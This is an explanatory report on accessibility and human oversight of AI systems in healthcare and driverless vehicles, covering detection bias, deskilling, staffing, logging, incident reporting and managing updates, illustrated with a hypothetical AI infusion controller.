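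Some people need more time to read a message or press a button. WCAG generally requires websites to let users turn off a time limit, lengthen it, or extend it when it is about to expire. Exceptions cover real-time events and limits that are essential to the activity, and one of these would probably apply to a time limit during an overdose.

A maker can easily miss these problems in usability tests. If 5% of nurses have a relevant hearing loss, nearly half of all tests with 15 nurses will include no one who has it.

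### A taxi without a driver

In The Progressive's *When You Take Away the Drivers* (2026), a wheelchair user describes how taxi drivers lower the ramp and strap the wheelchair down so that it doesn't move when the vehicle brakes. Even if a driverless taxi has enough room for a wheelchair, he can't use it unless something else does both tasks.

Few people with physical disabilities seem to have ridden in an autonomous vehicle. *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports a 2025 US survey for the American Foundation for the Blind, in which only 9 of 159 people with physical disabilities had done so. Among all respondents who had, 49% of blind and low-vision riders found the experience fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. Only 35 blind or low-vision riders answered, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The survey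 also defined autonomous vehicles loosely enough to include self-driving Teslas. The ratings are little guide to accessibility for wheelchair users, because people who cannot get into the vehicle cannot rate it.

The most common problems for blind riders were finding the car, a lack of sound cues, and unsafe or inaccurate drop-offs. A human driver can help a passenger find the car by calling out their name. But driverless cars also remove a barrier for riders with guide dogs. In WLRN's *Are Waymo's driverless cars the next step in accessibility?* (2026), a visually impaired therapist in Tampa explains that some human drivers illegally refuse the dogs, while Waymo allows them. She also liked the spoken notice that her destination was near.

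Sound cues are fairly cheap to add. Wheelchair access is harder. Streetsblog USA reports that no existing car both meets Waymo's specifications and admits a wheelchair, and that the floor batteries of electric cars get in the way of ramps. In February 2026, the engineering association SAE International published *Recommendations for ADS-DVs to Accommodate the Needs of People with Disabilities*, which addresses driverless vehicles at the design stage. Companies do not have to follow these recommendations.

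A "wheelchair" setting is also not enough for choosing a suitable drop-off point. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses a survey in which 135 people who use canes, walkers, scooters or wheelchairs judged whether they could pass barriers shown in street photographs. At least 80% of the users of a given aid agreed in only 36 of 260 combinations of photograph and aid. Letting riders state what they can manage would be safer than inferring it from the aid they use.

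### Does the AI detect everyone equally well?

Pedestrian detectors used in research miss children much more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight such detectors on street images from four data sets. The table shows the average share of pedestrians that the detectors missed.

| Images | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.8% | 43.9% |
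| Daytime | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% |

The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. Children are smaller and so occupy fewer pixels, which probably explains much of the gap. The averages for men and women, and for lighter and darker skin, differed by about one percentage point or less, although at night the detectors missed women somewhat more often than men.

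A more accurate detector can have a wider gap between its miss rates for adults and children. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate of the eight detectors, missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, a fivefold difference. The less accurate CSP missed 37.7% of adults and 50.4% of children. A company that reports only its overall miss rate could therefore show progress while most of the people its system still misses are children, at least near a school.

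These figures come from single images, so they are not the failure rates of robotaxis. A car's cameras capture a pedestrian in many successive images, and the car may also use radar and laser sensors. The extra images provide limited help, since a child who is small and in shadow in one image is probably small and in shadow in the next. The study is also a few years old, and its night results are based on only about 71 children.

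The evidence is more mixed for people with mobility aids. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven detectors on video of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes, and scored them by average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or makes false detections. YOLOX, the detector with the highest overall average, scored 88.9% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 66.2% for pedestrians without an aid and 16.2% for cane users.

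The low score for cane users overstates the problem, because the detectors had to name the right category. A cane user whom YOLOX labelled as an ordinary pedestrian counted as an error, though a car would presumably still brake for them. The label could matter for predicting movement, since someone who walks at half the usual speed takes twice as long to cross a road. The people in the video were graduate students acting the parts, and the camera was on a four-metre pole, so none of the scores transfers directly to a car.

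Sharma, Hade and Tian also found, in *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, that detectors can learn to recognise mobility aids. All five detectors scored highest on people with visible disabilities, perhaps because wheelchairs and walkers have regular shapes. But these people made up 16% of the labelled pedestrians, far more than on a typical street. The images came mainly from the internet, and only 196 were in the test set. The results suggest that poor detection of wheelchair users would mostly be due to missing data, which a company can fix, but they don't show whether any company has done so.

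Disability groups want US regulators to find out whether driverless vehicles detect disabled pedestrians. A submission to the Department of Transportation, posted on the United Spinal Association's site, calls for detection tests with pedestrians who cannot walk. It points out that wheelchair users often have to travel in the road where there is no usable pavement. A detector that relies on wheelchairs being on pavements or crossings could miss them there. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) has called for research on how disabled pedestrians and driverless vehicles interact.

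Article 16 of the AI Act does not address this problem, because the two directives it cites concern access to products and services. The Act's requirements on accuracy and representative data are more relevant, but they do not apply directly to cars.

### When access and safety conflict

A stop button that is easy to reach is also easy to hit by accident. Suppose people bump the infusion controller's small, recessed button once in 1,000 shifts. The hospital replaces it with a large one within a wheelchair user's reach, and people now bump it once in 100 shifts. The stopping rule used harm values of 60 for suddenly ending the infusion and 2 for switching to a simple fallback controller.

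| Button | What it does | Expected harm of accidental presses, per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Small and recessed | Ends the infusion | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 0.06 |
| Large and reachable | Ends the infusion | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6 |
| Large and reachable | Starts the fallback | 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02 |

The accessible button is the safest of the three if pressing it has a mild effect. Designers can therefore remove this conflict wherever a good fallback exists. The conflict remains for controls such as a ventilator's power switch, which need some protection. Requiring a double press or two simultaneous inputs can stop someone with a tremor or the use of one hand from using the control. A raised collar around a large button keeps elbows off and still lets a palm press it.

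Extra time for the operator is harder to provide. In the earlier time budget for a doubled rate, the nurse's own steps took 120 seconds, and there were 50 seconds to spare. If a nurse with limited mobility needs twice as long for those steps, she finishes 70 seconds too late and the patient is harmed. An alarm triggered by the doubled rate itself would give her enough time, but it would also produce more false alarms.

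Cars allow less room for this. Under UN Regulation 157, a carmaker may use sound instead of vibration for the first request to take over. A physical cue becomes compulsory only four seconds later, so a deaf driver who misses the visual signal could lose that time. Using vibration from the start would solve that problem. A driver who needs twenty seconds to get their hands to the wheel would still need a car that can deal with the hazard alone, because the hazard determines how much time is available.

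Medical fitness rules sometimes exclude people because a device is poorly designed. Litchman and colleagues report that some diabetes devices are labelled only for people with "adequate hearing", and that Medicaid plans in four US states pay for glucose monitors only if the patient or a caregiver can hear and see the alerts. If deaf people are not intended users, the maker has little reason to include them in its tests, so the next model's alarm may be just as hard for them to notice.

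Medical rules for operators can change when the evidence changes. Until 2018, US truck drivers who used insulin needed a special exemption to drive between states. Since then, a medical examiner has been able to certify them individually. Under the ADA, an employer may likewise exclude someone who poses a significant safety risk only after an individual assessment, and only if reasonable accommodation cannot remove the risk.

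Some people will remain excluded however much the interface improves, because the operator's job includes taking over by hand. A nurse who cannot use her hands might supervise the infusion controller very well by voice, but she could not ventilate a patient manually if the power failed. The ward could employ her if a colleague who can do so is always close by. Similarly, a blind person can't travel alone in a car that may require its occupant to drive, however good the warning is, but can travel alone in one that always stops safely by itself instead.

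## What must the organisation that runs the system keep doing?

A ward has to maintain the conditions that the infusion controller's safety depends on for as long as it uses the controller, just as a ward that employs a nurse on condition that a colleague is always close by has to keep a colleague on the rota every night. The maker tested the controller with trained nurses who each had three patients. Nurses' training or patient load can change without anyone deciding to make the controller less safe.

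Suppose that eighteen months after release, the hospital has not replaced several nurses who left, so each remaining nurse supervises five patients. Staff find a confirmation prompt annoying and have taught each other to clear it with a double tap. Nurses who joined in the past year have never set a sedative rate by hand. The ward now receives patients from a new liver unit, and they differ from the patients in the training records. An update has made the controller react faster to brain activity, so a loose sensor no longer produces the pattern that experienced nurses had learned to recognise.

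Every component still works. But if the share of rates that are wrong has risen from 1% to 1.5%, and nurses now catch 70% of these errors instead of 90%, the share of all rates that are wrong and stay uncorrected has risen from 0.1% to 0.45%. Nobody working at a single bedside is likely to notice that increase.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers that work on different timescales. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the model, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For the infusion controller, the layers might look like this:

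| Layer | Who | What they examine | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The nurse at the bedside | One patient's rate, readings and condition | Override the rate or start the fallback |
| Systemic | A senior nurse, a doctor and the maker's engineers | Overrides, alarms and errors across 20 beds | Change staffing, training, settings or the model |
| Compliance | The hospital's safety officer and the regulator | Whether staffing, training and software match the approved use | Order corrections or suspend use |

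A nurse who corrects a doubled rate may reasonably blame one loose sensor. Someone who sees five such corrections in a fortnight might find that all five sensors came from the same batch. The safety officer asks why nurses are rostered for five patients each when the instructions allow three.

The framework also helps a hospital work out why supervision is failing. To monitor the system, an overseer must have information available, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must be able to act, and the action must be feasible at the time. Short staffing mostly affects detection, while lost skill affects interpretation and the ability to act.

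How often the systemic layer meets affects how long a rise in errors can go unnoticed. Gaube and colleagues schedule routine quarterly reviews for automated insulin delivery, one of the worked examples. On a 20-bed ward, the infusion controller makes about 524,000 adjustments in a quarter. If the error rate rose from 1% to 1.5% just after a review, the controller would set about 2,600 extra wrong infusion rates before the next one. A weekly review, with an automatic alert for sudden changes, seems more suitable.

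Adding overseers can also weaken oversight, because each may leave a problem to the other. Applying the framework to a hiring example revealed this risk with two overseers. Gaube and colleagues worked through their examples on paper and did not measure whether the framework reduces harm, so for now it is mainly useful for finding tasks that nobody has been assigned.

### Do doctors lose skills after working with AI?

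The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

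The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these examinations. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648) (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The Hospitalist reports that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the season. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. The researchers were surprised that the drop was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. Chance could explain part of this difference, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend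 to do worse in the next three.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
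|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did significantly better with AI, but the improvement did not last after the AI was removed. Neither group then did significantly worse than before using it.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The studies also counted different growths, and the Norwegian doctors stopped using AI, while AI remained in routine use at the Polish centres. Doctors who have AI's help with some patients may search differently from doctors who know they will have none. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025)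 reports a more hopeful result for beginners. Doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

So loss of skill is a plausible risk, but its size is unknown. It could well be greater with the infusion controller, because the nurse stops setting rates altogether, while a doctor using AI still performs the whole colonoscopy.

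### What aviation does about manual practice

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and can make up missing ones in a simulator. Since 2019, their simulator training has also had to include hand-flown tasks such as slow flight and instrument arrivals. For everyday flights, the Federal Aviation Administration has only encouraged airlines, in a 2013 safety alert, to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable.

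Counting pilots' landings may not show whether they have kept the skills that fade most. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

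The nurse therefore has to practise choosing the rate as well as typing it in. A ward could have every nurse set the rate for one stable patient by hand for two hours a month, with the controller's rate hidden and the fixed ceiling still in force. The ward could then compare each nurse's rates with the controller's to see whether her judgement is changing.

### Staffing, drills and permission to stop

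A workload limit should reflect how often the supervisor will be busy when someone needs her. Suppose a nurse has three patients, and each needs 12 minutes of hands-on care an hour. If the controller makes a mistake with one patient, there is a 40% chance that the nurse is busy with one of the other two, who together take up 24 minutes of each hour. With four patients the chance is 60%, and with five it is 80%.

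The hospital also has to decide what happens when the ward is short of staff. Switching the controller off would give the nurse more work, so a limit that takes effect only after she is overloaded may make matters worse. It is better to check the rota before each shift, call in help or stop putting new patients on the controller. (Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes the necessary support a duty of the hospital.)

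Training needs to include system failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a decision aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. Nurses' training should therefore show them the controller mistaking a loose sensor for a waking patient, stopping work without warning and misjudging a patient with liver failure.

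Drills test whether the plan still works with the ward's current staff. A drill might simulate a network failure at night, with three patients needing manual control at once. The ward should time the response and include temporary staff. It also has to run enough drills to test each nurse regularly. If each drill tests one of 60 nurses, a monthly drill reaches each nurse once every five years, and testing everyone twice a year would take ten drills a month. Group drills would reduce that number but show less about how each nurse performs.

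Permission to stop does little good if people don't use it. Many airlines promise not to penalise pilots for abandoning a landing when the approach becomes unstable, but the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches. How people are treated when they stop unnecessarily probably matters more than the written policy. On the earlier figures for the fallback controller, a nurse should switch to it once she thinks the chance of a fault is above 2%. Most of her switches will then turn out to be unnecessary, so a manager who criticises her for them is punishing good decisions.

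Someone should review the overrides every week and sort them into justified, unjustified and unclear. A sharp rise in overrides may mean that the model has drifted, while a fall to nearly zero may mean that it has improved or that nobody is checking it any more. Reviewers therefore need to look at rates the nurses accepted as well. If 0.5% of those are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of missing them all, so it makes sense to also review every large or unusual change.

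### Oversight as a job

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes oversight bearable for the people who do it. In four workshops, experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests and then designed a better interface. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, to settle borderline cases, or to concentrate on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

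The participants wanted to understand their role, see how the AI reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful and talk to other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with SMART, a model from organisational psychology. In this model, good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and agency, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands.

Grading is not safety-critical, and the workshops did not test whether people catch more errors with a more satisfying interface. Following some preferences could be dangerous, because the cases a nurse enjoys checking may not be the ones where the controller fails. Still, a nurse who never learns what happened after her overrides has little reason to think they matter. The ward could tell her the outcomes and discuss a few difficult cases at the weekly review.

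### Human readiness levels

Engineers often describe a technology's maturity with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from NASA. A US standard published in 2021 adds a matching scale for how ready the technology is for people to use. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, group its levels into phases:

| Human readiness levels | Work | Infusion controller |
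|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Find out what people can do and need | Study how nurses sedate patients and define their tasks |
| 4 to 6 | Test prototypes in increasingly realistic settings | Move from printed screens to a simulated shift |
| 7 to 9 | Verify the system in operation, then keep monitoring it | Run a pilot, release it, and track catch rates and workload |

Comparing the two scales can show that a system's technology is more mature than its readiness for human use. Johnsen and Aminoff assessed an autonomous ferry that had reached technology level 4 to 5 but had only partly met human readiness levels 1 and 2. The low human readiness score partly reflects a lack of systematic documentation, since the project had done a good deal of human-factors work.

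Level 9 requires successful use across the full range of operating conditions, with systematic monitoring of how people and the system perform together. A hospital that goes from three patients per nurse to five is no longer operating under the conditions in which the controller reached its level. It seems right to treat the level as lapsed for that use until the hospital has tested the new staffing ratio.

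### What a log has to contain

Reviews and investigations both depend on records. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. According to VDE, these logs are meant to help detect risks, monitor the product after release and help deployers monitor its operation.

Two standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging for AI systems in general, and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. Neither was final in early June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists ISO/IEC 24970 as under publication, with up to seven weeks of production left, while StandICT.eu's page of the same title lists it as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 went out for enquiry on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it in May 2027.

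In the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can include a time, a source, a type of event (such as a user override), the data themselves and a severity. An invented log of the doubled rate might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 03:10:00 | Controller version 4.2 raises the rate from 4.0 to 8.0. Brain activity up, signal quality poor |
| 03:13:10 | The low-pressure alarm sounds |
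| 03:13:55 | The nurse opens the patient's screen, which shows "8.0, automatic" |
| 03:14:55 | The nurse takes control of the sedative; the AI keeps control of the blood-pressure drug |
| 03:15:10 | The nurse enters 4.0, and the pump confirms it |
| 03:45:10 | The controller asks to resume. Nobody responds |

An investigator reconstructing a handover has to know who controlled what at each moment, what the screen showed and whether the machine carried out the instruction. The missing response at 03:45 also matters, and the European draft counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event. But the draft's definition of traceability under Article 12 is too narrow for reconstructing a handover. The log must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A maker could arguably meet that requirement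 without recording what the screen showed.

Clocks also have to agree. The nurse took control 105 seconds after the alarm, but if the alarm's clock is 90 seconds slow, the combined log will show 195 seconds. The ISO/IEC draft only recommends timestamps, and lets their precision depend on the event and the system's purpose.

For irreversible harm, the European draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Hospitals should also limit who may use logs to judge individual nurses. Staff who expect every delay to count against them have a reason to acknowledge alarms before looking at the patient.

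### Reporting incidents

Under EU medical-device law, the maker must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious decline in health. The limit is two days for a serious threat to public health. In the United States, makers generally have 30 days, and hospitals must report a death linked to a device within 10 working days. The AI Act sets its own deadlines, but for medical devices it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law covers the rest.

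Under EU device law, a near miss can count as a serious incident if it might have led to death or serious harm. But it has to involve something like a malfunction, worsening performance, poor information or a use error caused by the design. If the controller doubles a rate by mistake and its instructions include a warning that 1% of rates are wrong, the maker could argue that the controller performed as described. Makers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents. These reports could reveal drift, but only if hospitals tell makers about the incidents.

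Many useful reports concern events that nobody is legally required to report. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A hospital ward could run a small version in which a nurse writes two sentences about a confusing screen. She could explain that she thought she was looking at another patient's record, which a log of the buttons she pressed would not show.

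### When an update changes what operators have learned

An update can reduce the AI's errors and still let more of them reach patients. Suppose the old controller sets 10 wrong rates in every 1,000. Eight are for patients with liver failure, whom nurses have learned to watch, and the nurses catch 90% of those errors. They catch half of the other two, so on average 1.8 wrong rates per 1,000 reach patients. The new version sets five wrong rates in every 1,000, but all are for patients with whom nurses don't expect problems. If nurses catch half of these, an average of 2.5 per 1,000 reach patients.

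In experiments on human-AI teams, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found that an update that made the AI more accurate could make the team perform worse if the AI's new errors conflicted with what users had learned. A maker should therefore report which cases got worse as well as the new average accuracy.

In the United States, makers of AI medical devices can get the FDA to authorise some updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises it, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without a new application for each one. For example, the maker of the infusion controller might plan to retrain the model every year and release the retrained version only if accuracy does not fall for any major patient group. The plan could not extend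 the controller from adults to children, because that would change its intended use.

The EU AI Act has a similar idea. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Both approaches spare makers a full review of every improvement, which should encourage them to fix known errors. But a plan that tests only the model can approve an update that confuses its supervisors. The trigger for new usability testing should be a change in what operators need to know or do:

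| Update | What nurses may have to relearn | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Faster software, identical rates | Nothing | A short notice |
| Far fewer errors of the same kinds | How often to expect an error | Measure the catch rate again |
| Errors in different patients | Whom to watch closely | Retrain nurses and test them on the new errors |
| Overrides expire after 30 minutes | What happens after they intervene | Run a new usability test and retrain everyone before release |
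| Use on children | Most of what they know | Repeat the whole process, including regulatory approval |

Makers can also learn from air traffic control, where Gaube and colleagues report that changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. After similar testing, the infusion maker could release the update on one ward and keep the old version ready to restore if overrides or alarms increase. The hospital needs notice before each release and a way to tell who has had the training. Otherwise, a nurse returning from leave may find out only during a night shift that her override now expires.
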